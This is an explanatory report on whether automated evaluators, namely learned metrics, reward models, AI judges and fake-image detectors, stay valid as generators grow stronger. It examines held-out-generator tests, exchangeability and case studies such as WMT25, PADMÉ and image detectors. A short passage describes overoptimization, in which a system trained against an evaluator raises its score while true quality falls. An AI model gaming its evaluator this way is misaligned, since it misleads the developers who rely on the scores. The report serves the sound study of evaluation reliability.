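# Do automated evaluators stay valid as the AI systems they grade become stronger?

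## What automated evaluators are and how their validity is measured

An automated evaluator is a program that scores or ranks an AI system's output in place of a person. The system it grades is the generator. Developers of translation software, chatbots, summarizers and image generators rely on automated evaluators because human grading is expensive and does not scale, as Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) note in their review of the field, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*.

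*LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting AI evaluators, uses a definition of validity from the social sciences, in which a measurement is valid when people can meaningfully interpret its scores in relation to the concept it should assess. Researchers estimate validity by comparing an evaluator's scores with human labels or, when a task has a known answer, with that answer.

### Kinds of evaluator

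A reference-based metric compares an output with a version that a person wrote. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts the words and short runs of words that a translation shares with a human one, and penalizes translations that are too short. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), a report on a yearly competition among translation evaluators, uses the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" as an example. If the human reference is "We don't speak Italian", the mistranslation "I don't speak Spanish" shares two of its four words with the reference, while "None of us knows Italian", which has the right meaning, shares only one of its five.

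A learned metric replaces the counting with a model trained on human ratings. COMET-22 takes in the source sentence, the translation and the reference, and outputs a number. Its developers trained it on human scores for entries in earlier translation competitions. A more recent example is MetricX-25, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. They fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma 3, an openly available language model, on public ratings of translations.

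A reward model is a learned evaluator whose score serves as the training signal for another model. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train one. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training then minimizes −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer, r₂ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because training constrains only the difference between scores, not their absolute level.

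An AI judge is a language model, or a model that handles both images and text, used as the grader. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model with no extra training for grading. For example, the organizers of the WMT25 competition sent GPT-4.1 and eleven other models a template asking for a translation score, with no worked examples. A fine-tuned judge has been trained further to grade. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to read a mathematics problem with one right and one wrong solution, write an explanation, and then name the better solution.

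The categories overlap. MetricX-25 is a fine-tuned language model, and a judge becomes a reward model when someone trains another system on its verdicts. The important difference for this report is that learned metrics, reward models and fine-tuned judges are all trained on outputs from the generators that existed when their makers gathered the data.

### Uses

Evaluators serve to rank systems, to report an absolute score and to give a training signal. These uses make different demands.

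To rank systems correctly, an evaluator only has to give the better system a higher average score. Random mistakes on single outputs largely cancel over a big test set, and an error that raises every system's score by the same amount does not change the ranking. But if a developer reports that 82% of a model's summaries contain no factual mistake, the second kind of error makes that figure too high. Oliva and colleagues conclude that the text metrics they reviewed highlight particular dimensions of quality and do not provide an absolute measure of performance.

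An evaluator used for training has to distinguish between similar outputs, because the model being trained (the policy) produces several answers to one prompt and learns from the differences in their scores. Picking the best of several answers requires the same ability. An evaluator that adds ten points to every long answer can still rank systems correctly if they all write answers of similar length, but a policy trained on its scores will learn to write long answers.

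Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model which orders every pair of outputs correctly can still improve a policy arbitrarily slowly in training. This happens when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce, so training gets almost no signal about which to favor. The spread of these scores depends on both the policy and the reward model, so a reward model that works well for one language model can be a poor choice for another.

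### Measures of validity

The most common measure is correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. The choice of which scores to correlate matters a good deal. In the invented example below, three translation systems each translate two segments (sentences or short passages), and a person and a metric score the results.

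| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1, human | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Segment 1, metric | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Segment 2, human | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Segment 2, metric | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Average, human | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Average, metric | 60 | 70 | 80 |

The same metric on the same data can get different correlations, depending on how they are calculated. System-level correlation compares the systems' averages, and here it is a perfect 1. Segment-level correlation, as *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) defines it, is the average of the correlations within each segment, which here are −1 and 1 and so average to 0. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes an alternative some researchers use, which is to pool all the scores before correlating them, and this gives 0.28.

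*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge's pooled correlation with reference scores can overstate how well it chooses between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Its correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 when answers to all prompts were pooled, which many teams would accept, but 0.27 within a single prompt. When it had to pick the best of four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have achieved. Scores varied mostly between prompts, so the pooled correlation mainly reflected agreement about which prompts tended to get good answers. Landesberg grants that a pooled correlation may still be appropriate for comparing whole models.

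Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the evaluator orders the same way people do. In the table, the metric orders all three pairs of systems correctly (100%) but only three of the six pairs of translations within segments (50%). *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) explains soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how statistically certain each difference is, for both the metric and the human raters. The WMT25 competition used the soft version for systems and a pairwise accuracy that allows for ties for segments. GPT-4.1 had the highest system-level score of any evaluator, 0.849, but its segment-level score of 0.489 put it in the eighteenth rank group. The simple metric chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, scored 0.789 for systems and 0.554 for segments. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and do not claim to explain it, but they note that the texts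 were longer and harder than in earlier years.

Judges that compare two answers often favor the one in a particular position, either first or second. Consistent accuracy guards against this by showing each pair in both orders and counting the judge as correct only if it picks the better answer both times. Suppose a judge sees ten pairs and is right in both orders on six, in one order on three and in neither on one. Its ordinary accuracy over the twenty showings is 75%, and its consistent accuracy is 60%. Random guessing scores 25% on average on this measure, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. Consistent accuracy figures therefore look low to readers used to ordinary accuracy. Singh and colleagues recorded 31% for Llama-3.1-8B, before any training as a judge, on pairs of mathematics solutions from weaker models, which is not much better than guessing.

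Other evaluators accept or reject one output at a time. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a program that accepts everything is 90% accurate, even though it catches none of the incorrect answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines balanced accuracy as the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of incorrect answers rejected. The program that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the average of 100% and 0%.

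Balanced accuracy depends on the score threshold the evaluator uses to accept or reject outputs, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Suppose two faithful summaries score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unfaithful ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The faithful summary scores higher in three of the four faithful-unfaithful pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. If a change in the generator halves every score, AUROC stays at 0.75, but an evaluator that accepts everything above 0.5 rejects all four summaries, and its balanced accuracy drops from 75% to 50%. An evaluator can therefore have a high AUROC on new outputs even if its old threshold no longer separates good outputs from bad ones.

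Calibration measures how closely a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. If a judge assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 verdicts and 70 are right, its calibration error on those verdicts is 20 percentage points. The error also depends on how the confidence is obtained. Landesberg found an average error of 0.12 when GPT-5 stated a probability that one answer was better, and 0.27 when the probability came from the model's raw output probabilities.

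The last and simplest measure is the deviation of the reported score from the human score. When an evaluator passes 62 of 100 images and people pass 80, the deviation is −18 points. A deviation of zero does not show that the evaluator agrees with people on each image, because ten wrongly accepted images and ten wrongly rejected ones also produce a deviation of zero.

All these measures treat the labels as the standard, but an evaluator can agree with labels for poor reasons. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested simple programs that used only the surface form of answers. The programs reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. The researchers also tested AI judges with two kinds of edit. Judges that scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict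 when an edit left the relevant quality unchanged scored only 0.319 for changing it when a small edit altered that quality. An evaluator may therefore agree well with people because good answers in the tested outputs happen to look a certain way, and good answers from other AI systems may look different.

### What "stronger" can mean

One way a generator can be stronger is to have higher average quality. This alone changes how far an evaluator's scores can be trusted, even if the evaluator is as likely as before to accept a correct answer or an incorrect one. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. It then accepts 67.5% of answers from a generator that is right half the time and 89.5% from one that is right 90% of the time, so a true gain of 40 percentage points appears as 22. Its rejections also become less reliable. About 8% of the answers it rejects from the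 weaker generator are correct, compared with 43% from the stronger one. Balanced accuracy is 77.5% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect either change.

A stronger generator may also make different and subtler errors. Zhou and colleagues had the same models check solutions from weak and strong generators, using problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones would make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason coherently from it, leaving few visible signs of error. This change in how the evaluator treats wrong answers can be studied separately from a change in the proportion of right answers. Singh and colleagues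 hold that proportion fixed by always pairing one right solution with one wrong solution from the same model.

Optimizing outputs against an evaluator can also inflate its scores. Suppose a generator writes many answers that each deserve 70 points, and the evaluator's random errors run up to ten points either way. The average score will be close to 70, but if only the top-scoring answer is kept, its score approaches 80 even though it is no better than the others. Training a policy on the score selects for high scores far more persistently, and can lead to overoptimization, where the score rises while true quality falls. The resulting system will look stronger by its scores, even if it has improved only at raising them.

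Developers often show that an evaluator works on models whose outputs were not in its training data, and take this as evidence that it will work on future models. Does that inference hold when the future models are better on average, make errors that are harder to notice, or have been optimized against the evaluator?

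## What a held-out-generator test can and cannot show

A held-out-generator test checks an evaluator on outputs from generators that supplied none of its training data. It is stricter than the usual machine-learning test, which sets aside a random tenth or so of the labeled examples. With a random split, every generator in the test also supplied training examples, so an evaluator can score well by relying on patterns specific to those generators.

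### The procedure and its variants

The basic version, leave-one-generator-out, has five steps:

1. The developer collects outputs from several generators, with human labels.
2. The developer sets aside everything that one generator produced.
3. The evaluator trains on the rest.
4. The developer compares its scores with the labels on the outputs set aside.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 for each generator and averages the results.

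*EarlyEval* (2026) uses this design for programs that predict early in an AI agent's run whether the agent will complete its task. An agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools. Holding out one agent at a time on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, still allowed the training data to contain the same model in a different scaffold, or the same scaffold around a different model. *EarlyEval* therefore includes two stricter tests, one that removes every run with the held-out agent's model from the training data and another that removes every run with its scaffold.

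Related language models cause the same difficulty. Versions of one model often share data and training methods, so training an evaluator on one partly prepares it for the next. Leave-one-family-out testing holds out all the versions together. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) applied it to eight methods that estimate a model's benchmark score from a tenth of the questions, and their estimates still had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91 with the true scores. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026), a study of language models trained on their own output, held out one of three families at a time and also chose its classifier's input features using only the other two.

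That last precaution matters because a developer who picks the best of many versions by their held-out scores has, in effect, trained on the held-out data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured this effect in image classifiers, using seven collections of images that each contain several domains, such as photographs and cartoons. Choosing training settings with data from the held-out domain instead of the training domains raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 67.0% to 68.9%, and the accuracy of one specialized method on one collection from 51.8% to 70.2%.

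In a release-date split, every test generator was released after every training generator. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (2026) used this split to test methods that predict a model's results on multilingual benchmarks from other models' results. The researchers started with 39 model configurations with recorded release dates and took the ten newest as targets. They dropped two older configurations that belonged to the same group as a target, which left 27 to learn from. Some commercial models are updated without a change of name. For these, the researchers used the date of first public availability, which may not match the version tested.

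The cutoff can also move, which gives several forward-looking results instead of one. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted each new model's benchmark scores using only models released before it, which meant 23 earlier models for DeepSeek-R1 and 34 for GPT-4.1. Researchers have also used release dates to compare judges of generated images. The developers of BLEURT, a learned translation metric, instead split their data by quality, with more of the poorer translations in training and more of the better ones in testing.

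*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that chooses which AI judges to trust for each text, and reports that the system generalizes to unseen domains. The test left out one of three sources of questions and documents at a time, so the result is evidence about new subject matter, not about new generators.

Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, did hold out generators, but not completely. Their method combines many cheap AI-judge scores with a few human labels. It assigns ten numbers to each generator m, each prompt p and each rater r, and estimates the generator's ability on that prompt, according to that rater, as

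Ψ(m, p, r) = Σ Θ(m, l) · A(p, l) · Γ(r, l), summed over l = 1 to 10.

The AI-judge scores determine the numbers for generators, prompts and AI judges. Human labels then determine the numbers for the human rater. In the leave-one-out check, the researchers withheld all human labels for one generator but kept its AI-judge scores. They computed the generator's ten numbers from those scores and predicted how people would rate it.

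The predictions came close to the human results on one image benchmark and two text benchmarks, which the researchers describe as predicting the performance of unseen models. More precisely, the relation between AI and human judgments they learned from the other generators also held for the one left out. They did not order the generators by date, so the check does not show whether the relation would hold for a later generator.

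### What the average estimates

Write R(g) for the evaluator's error on generator g, for instance the share of g's mistakes that it misses. With k generators, the test reports the average

R̄ = [R(g₁) + R(g₂) + … + R(gₖ)] / k.

This estimates the evaluator's average error over generators like those held out. Several detectors of AI-generated images have passed tests of this kind, and their low R̄ was a fact about the generators in the pool. To get from such results to a model that does not exist yet, a developer needs at least one further assumption:

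- The future model is exchangeable with the held-out generators.
- R depends on features of the outputs, and the held-out generators covered the range of those features that the future model will show.
- R follows a trend that will continue.

Researchers who study domain generalization, the problem of making a model work on kinds of data missing from its training, have for years faced the same choice of what to hold out. Their version of the test is leave-one-domain-out, which the survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) calls the most common strategy. It also warns that results depend heavily on which domain the researcher leaves out.

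### Exchangeability

Generators are exchangeable if nothing known in advance makes a high error more likely for one than for another. Formally, reordering the generators does not change the joint probability of their R values. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state the equivalent assumption for domains, that training and test domains all come from one "meta-distribution". They call the assumptions behind domain generalization untestable and write that "only time can tell if we have made a good choice."

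Developers release a new model partly because it is better than its predecessors, and it comes after all of them, so it is not a random draw from a pool of past models. If either strength or release date affects R, exchangeability fails.

A developer can at least look for signs that exchangeability fails by listing the held-out errors in order of generator release. Under exchangeability, every order is equally likely, so four errors would rise steadily from oldest to newest only one time in 24. A jumbled order is weaker evidence for exchangeability, because a few past generators may have been too similar to reveal a trend.

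The domain-generalization literature shows how much can go wrong when time matters. In *Wild-Time* (2022), Yao, Choi and colleagues trained models on earlier data and tested them on later data. They compared this with accuracy on examples held out at random from the training years. Ordinary training lost accuracy on all five tasks that they scored that way:

| Task | Same years as training | Later years |
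|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook photographs | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| News category from headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Research field from paper titles | 53.8% | 45.9% |

On a sixth task, predicting deaths in hospital, AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.73. None of the 13 training methods that Yao and colleagues compared, including several designed for shifts between domains, was consistently more robust than ordinary training. But they deliberately selected datasets with substantial drops, so their results do not show how common such drops are. An evaluator might face a smaller change or a negligible one.

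### Features and their range

Exchangeability is not necessary if the developer knows what R depends on. The future model then only has to resemble earlier models in the ways that affect the evaluator.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows why the range matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees, and left out one angle at a time. Accuracy was 98.9% to 99.1% when the left-out angle lay between angles in the training data, but 95.6% at 0 degrees and 96.7% at 75 degrees, the two ends of the range. The error rate at the ends was three to four times as high, although accuracy averaged 98.0% over all six angles. Most leave-one-out rounds test interpolation (prediction inside a known range), but a generator stronger than any before it falls outside that range, as the end angles do when they are left out.

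For evaluators, a feature likely to matter is the kind of mistake a generator makes. Take an invented evaluator that catches 95% of gross errors, such as a made-up name, and 55% of subtle ones, such as a slightly wrong date. If a share p of a generator's errors is gross, the evaluator catches

0.95p + 0.55(1 − p) = 0.55 + 0.40p

of them all. Four past generators and one new model might look like this:

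| Generator | Gross errors | Subtle errors | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | 87% |
| Second | 75% | 25% | 85% |
| Third | 70% | 30% | 83% |
| Fourth | 65% | 35% | 81% |
| New model | 10% | 90% | 59% |

In the test on the four past generators, the evaluator catches an average of 84% of errors, with little variation between generators. On the new model it catches 59%, so R rises from an average of 16% to 41%. The evaluator's catch rate for each kind of error is unchanged, but the new model makes more of the kinds it tends to miss. This trend was already present in the past generators, but it was hard to see in the average and was small only because the mix of errors had changed slowly.

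A developer who had sorted the errors by kind could have predicted the 59%, since the past generators made plenty of both kinds. That prediction holds only if the two catch rates stay fixed. Subtle errors vary, and the new model's may be harder to notice than the old ones. If the evaluator catches only 30% of them, its overall catch rate falls to 36.5%. The results of Zhou and colleagues on wrong mathematics solutions from weak and strong generators suggest that such a fall is realistic.

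*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) comes close to testing this assumption directly. The researchers had a second generator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrite 200 flawed answers from GPT-4o, keeping the questions and error types the same and the average subtlety nearly the same. They then gave both sets to seven AI judges. The judges' rankings within each error type largely carried over from one generator to the other, as one would expect if an error's type and subtlety matter more than its source.

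Omissions were an exception, with a rank correlation of only 0.25, although the judges' scores on the new omissions were so close that chance could have reordered them. The strongest judge overall was the worst at noticing omissions in the Claude-written answers, and the weakest tied for first. If omissions became a larger share of the errors, the ranking of judges could therefore reverse even if no judge changed. The correlations compare only rankings, so they would stay high even if every judge became less accurate by the same amount.

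### Trends

If R has been rising, extrapolating the trend may help, but the prediction depends on which variable is used. In the invented example, the catch rate fell two points with each new generator, so a straight line based on release order predicts 79% for the fifth. The catch rate also fell two points for every five-point drop in the share of gross errors, so a straight line based on that share predicts 59%, which is correct. The predictions differ because the fifth generator was only one release after the fourth, but its share of gross errors was 55 points lower.

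Real trends are less regular. In the yearbook task, Yao and colleagues found higher accuracy on photographs from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, even though the later ones were further from the training years. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined language models on dated material from 12 datasets and found that how performance changed over time depended on the task and the model. Recent results best predicted future ones, and the researchers warn that pooling them with old results can distort predictions and even reverse rankings. R̄ pools results in this way, weighting the oldest generator as heavily as the newest.

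*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) studied a related problem by training a program to predict language models' scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. The program extrapolated well to prompts with more worked examples than those in its training data, explaining over 90% of the variation in scores, but extrapolating to larger models remained hard. Adding a tenth of the results from the unfamiliar setting to the training data could greatly improve the predictions.

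*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* also found that a few measurements on a new model help predict its other scores. With one of DeepSeek-R1's benchmark scores as input, the median error in predicting the rest was 12.0 points. With ten scores, it was 3.7 points. For an evaluator, the equivalent would be a small set of human labels on the new generator's outputs. Those labels would measure R directly on that generator, so the developer would no longer be relying on the held-out-generator test alone.

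### The sample size is the number of generators

Suppose a developer tests an evaluator on five held-out generators, with 1,000 labeled outputs from each, and finds an average accuracy of 80%. Treating the 5,000 outputs as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, but that margin applies only to the average accuracy on these five generators. Predicting accuracy on a sixth requires an estimate of how much accuracy varies between generators, and the developer has only five generators from which to estimate it.

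If the accuracies have a standard deviation of s across k exchangeable generators, and roughly follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for one new generator is

average ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k).

Here t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which accounts for estimating s from few observations. The 1 under the root represents the new generator's departure from the average, and 1/k represents uncertainty about the average itself. With five generators and a standard deviation of 6 points, t is 2.78 and the interval is 2.78 × 6 × √1.2, or about 18 points either way. If the average is 80%, the interval for the next generator runs from about 62% to 98%.

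With the same standard deviation, other numbers of generators give these margins:

| Generators | Margin for the average | Margin for one new generator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±14.9 | ±29.8 |
| 5 | ±7.4 | ±18.2 |
| 10 | ±4.3 | ±14.2 |
| 20 | ±2.8 | ±12.9 |

Labeling more outputs from the same generators removes measurement noise but not real differences between generators. Adding generators narrows the margin for a new one considerably at first, but never below about 12 points, because individual generators still differ from the average. All these figures assume that the new generator is exchangeable with the past ones. In the invented example, the four past catch rates give a prediction interval of 75% to 93%, and the new model's catch rate of 59% is far outside it.

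Published pools are often small by this standard. *Richness Is Not Evenness* reports an average AUROC of 0.935 with a whole model family held out, but its 660 rows cover only three families, and GPT-2 supplies 381 of the rows. Maia Polo and colleagues had four generators on each of two benchmarks and ten on the third. The set of ten has nearly 5,000 human comparisons, but its models come from only five companies, and four of the ten are versions of Anthropic's Claude. Holding out Claude Opus 4 therefore still leaves Claude Sonnet 4 in the data. If related models resemble each other, these ten generators provide less information than ten unrelated ones would.

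### PADMÉ and a pool of small generators

A pool can be narrow as well as small. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) presents a cheap way to produce test data for AI judges of agents. It uses simulated customer-service tasks in four areas (airlines, banking, retail and telecoms) and three criteria (friendliness, clear communication and resolving the customer's problem). For each combination of task and criterion, a language model writes instructions that steer an agent toward bad, acceptable or good behavior. The same agent model then performs the task twice, with instructions for two different levels of behavior, and the run with the higher intended level counts as better.

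Agents do not always follow such instructions, so two language models compare the runs without knowing the intended levels. Both are among the three models that serve as agents, so they sometimes judge their own runs. The method keeps a pair only if both models prefer the run intended to be better, and it retries rejected combinations up to twice. It produced 1,000 pairs from 1,125 combinations for $23.63. In a check of 150 first-attempt pairs, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the intended label on 73.3% of all 150 pairs and 84.6% of the 104 that passed the filter.

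The researchers then had 25 language models score every run separately. A model got a pair right only if it gave the better run a strictly higher score. Accuracy ranged from 36.8% for Qwen3-4B to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5. Average accuracy across the 25 models was 74.9% on runs by gpt-oss-120b, 70.5% on runs by gpt-oss-20b and 65.1% on runs by nemotron-lightning-3.5.

PADMÉ is not a leave-one-out test, because Chang and colleagues did not train the judges. But applying its results to another agent raises the same problem of generalizing from a pool. The 2,000 runs come from three generators, whose average accuracies have a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The formula above gives a 95% prediction interval of roughly 46% to 95% for a fourth exchangeable generator. Part of the spread among the three may come from the tasks, since the models performed different combinations of task and criterion.

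All three generators are also small, with between 3 and 5.1 billion active parameters (those used to process each token). Chang and colleagues list this narrow range as a limitation. The largest open model among their judges, Kimi K3, has 104 billion active parameters. Extrapolating from these three generators to larger ones would be risky. Judges were more accurate on generators with more active parameters, but three results would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and a straight line through them passes 100% accuracy before 11 billion active parameters.

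But another of their results suggests that judges could become less accurate as agents improve. Average accuracy was 73.2% when judges compared bad runs with acceptable ones and 73.6% when they compared bad with good, but 63.4% when they compared acceptable with good. If stronger agents produce fewer bad runs, more of the comparisons will be between acceptable and good ones.

Chang and colleagues offer PADMÉ as a procedure that developers can repeat whenever their agents change. Repeating it would put the new agent's own runs into the test, so developers would have a new measurement instead of an extrapolation. The labels would still depend on whether the steering instructions work on a stronger agent and whether the filtering models can tell its acceptable runs from its good ones.

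## Detectors of generated images: tests passed on unseen generators, then newer generators arrived

A detector of AI-generated images estimates whether an AI system made a picture. It judges an image's origin, not its quality, so it is only loosely comparable to reward models and AI judges. But researchers have tested detectors on generators they weren't trained on since at least 2019, and several new kinds of image generator have appeared since then, so early test results can be compared with later performance. The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes the usual view that success on unseen generators cannot guarantee success on future ones, but "provides crucial empirical evidence."

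Quality evaluators can also pass a test on held-out generators by relying on a feature that those generators happen to share. But the size of detectors' failures does not carry over to quality evaluators. A detector relies on differences between generated and real images, which shrink as generators improve and would vanish with a perfect generator. Differences in quality do not vanish in this way, since people can still prefer one excellent summary to another. Detectors' labels are also more certain, because researchers who generate their own test images know which ones are fake, whereas quality labels depend on human opinion.

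### Eleven generators with a common design

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a standard image classifier to detect generated images, using 360,000 real photographs and 360,000 images from a single generator, ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its images from real ones. The researchers randomly blurred or compressed some of the classifier's training images, which made it more robust to ordinary image processing and usually better at detecting images from other generators.

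They then tested it on ten generators it had not seen. They measured average precision, which, like AUROC, depends only on how the detector ranks the images. It is 1 when every generated image scores higher than every real one, and about 0.5 for random guessing when half the images are generated. The detector averaged 0.90 across the ten generators and scored at least 0.88 on eight of them. The exceptions were a program that sharpens low-resolution photographs (0.64) and one that swaps faces in videos (0.66).

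The generator StyleGAN2 came out after Wang and colleagues first wrote their paper. A version of their detector trained with less blurring and compression did well on it, scoring 0.991. They concluded that training on today's generators can work well for future ones, "given that they use similar underlying building blocks."

That condition turned out to be important. All eleven generators, including ProGAN, build an image by repeatedly enlarging a grid of numbers and applying convolutions, which combine each point with its neighbors. This process can leave faint repeating patterns, and the researchers found them in most of the generated images. ProGAN's images had relatively few, so the visible patterns may be only part of what the detector learned.

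### What happened with diffusion models

In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) ran the same detector on newer kinds of generator: diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, and DALL-E mini, which builds an image piece by piece. The table below combines their results with the average precision that Wang and colleagues had reported for two GANs.

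| Generator | Average precision | Generated images caught | Accuracy with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.97 | 62.9% | 90.9% |
| GauGAN | 0.98 | 59.1% | 93.5% |
| Latent Diffusion | 0.66 | 3.1% | 63.2% |
| Guided Diffusion | 0.69 | 4.7% | 65.2% |
| DALL-E mini | 0.66 | 4.9% | 60.1% |

The detector still recognized more than 98% of the real photographs in each test, so it was labeling almost everything as real. The threshold was part of the problem. Even on the two GANs, the detector missed about 40% of generated images with its original threshold, a weakness that average precision does not measure. But when Ojha and colleagues used the test labels to choose the best threshold for each generator, accuracy on the three newer generators reached only 60% to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector's scores contained too little information about these images for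 a new threshold to fix it.

To find out why, the researchers plotted how the detector represented images internally. ProGAN images formed one tight cluster, while real photographs and diffusion images were mixed together in another. The detector had apparently learned to recognize ProGAN-like traces and label everything else as real, which the researchers call using the real class as a "sink". The diffusion images lacked the repeating patterns that the researchers saw in images from two GANs.

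The detector's failure on diffusion images is more likely due to differences in the traces that generators leave than to higher image quality. Ojha and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on Latent Diffusion images and tested it on the older GANs, where its average precision was only 0.60. Higher quality cannot explain a failure on older generators. Traces can also differ between GANs. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), the detector that Wang and colleagues had designed was 97.6% accurate on ProGAN, but 55.8% on StyleGAN3 and 50.4% on R3GAN, both later GANs.

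The original test on ten unseen generators was therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared. If most of the ten shared the traces that the detector relied on, the test was closer to one independent observation than to ten. Its results were a reasonable guide to StyleGAN2, which also shared those traces, but the new designs could not be treated as more samples from the same population.

Ojha and colleagues proposed detecting fakes with features from a network that had not been trained for that task. They chose CLIP, which had learned to match 400 million images with their captions. They left CLIP unchanged ("frozen") and trained only a simple linear classifier on its output, again using only ProGAN images and real photographs. Accuracy was 94% on Latent Diffusion in its standard setting, 70% on Guided Diffusion and 87% on DALL-E mini. Freezing CLIP made the difference, since accuracy on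 Latent Diffusion was 51% when they retrained the whole network on the same images.

### Fakes in circulation

The new detector had now passed a held-out-generator test that included different families of generator. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested it on 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-made, on social media or through a free detection service called TrueMedia.org. They compared three detectors' AUROC on these images with their AUROC on the data from their original papers:

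| Detector | Original test data | Images from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ojha and colleagues' detector | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 |

All three performed close to chance. The detector from Ojha and colleagues labeled nearly every image as fake, the opposite error from its predecessor's.

It is unclear how much of this drop came from newer generators. People tended to submit images they could not classify themselves, so the collection contains many difficult cases. Chandra and colleagues kept only images with photorealistic faces, and they counted real photographs altered with AI as fake. Text overlaid on some images also lowered accuracy, even for detectors retrained on part of the collection. If unfamiliar generators had been the only problem, retraining should have helped a great deal, but the three retrained detectors reached only 61% to 69% accuracy. The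 researchers suspect they had too few images for retraining to work. The best commercial detector reached an AUROC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 82%, although its maker may have trained it on more recent data.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) gives clearer evidence about time, because its images all come from one source. The researchers collected 10,866 AI-generated images that users of the social network X had flagged between 2023 and 2025, and matched them by year with real images that had misleading captions. They ran fixed versions of three specialized detectors and three general-purpose AI models on the whole collection. The share of generated images caught fell for all six. The largest recorded drops were those of two specialized detectors, RINE and B-Free:

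| Detector | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% |

The rate of false alarms on real images stayed fairly stable. As with the ProGAN detector, the main problem was that generated images passed as real. The dates show when people posted the images, not when the generators came out, and the kinds of images that users flag may also have changed. Still, a steady decline across such different systems is hard to explain unless newer generators played a part.

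### Generators in order of release

Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues point out in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) that the usual test on unseen generators "often overlooks the temporal evolution of generative techniques." Splitting the generators into training and test sets by release date corrects this.

Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, were the first to test image detectors on generators in order of release. They added images from 14 generators, dating from June 2020 to March 2023, to the training data one generator at a time, and after each step tested the detector on the generators still to come. For many of the generators, the detector's AUROC was 0.98 or higher just before their own images entered the training data, but its accuracy was erratic. On GLIDE, a diffusion model, AUROC was perfect, but the detector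 caught only 15% of the images because its threshold for labeling an image as generated was wrong. It also caught relatively few images from Adobe Firefly, the last generator in the sequence, even after training on the other 13.

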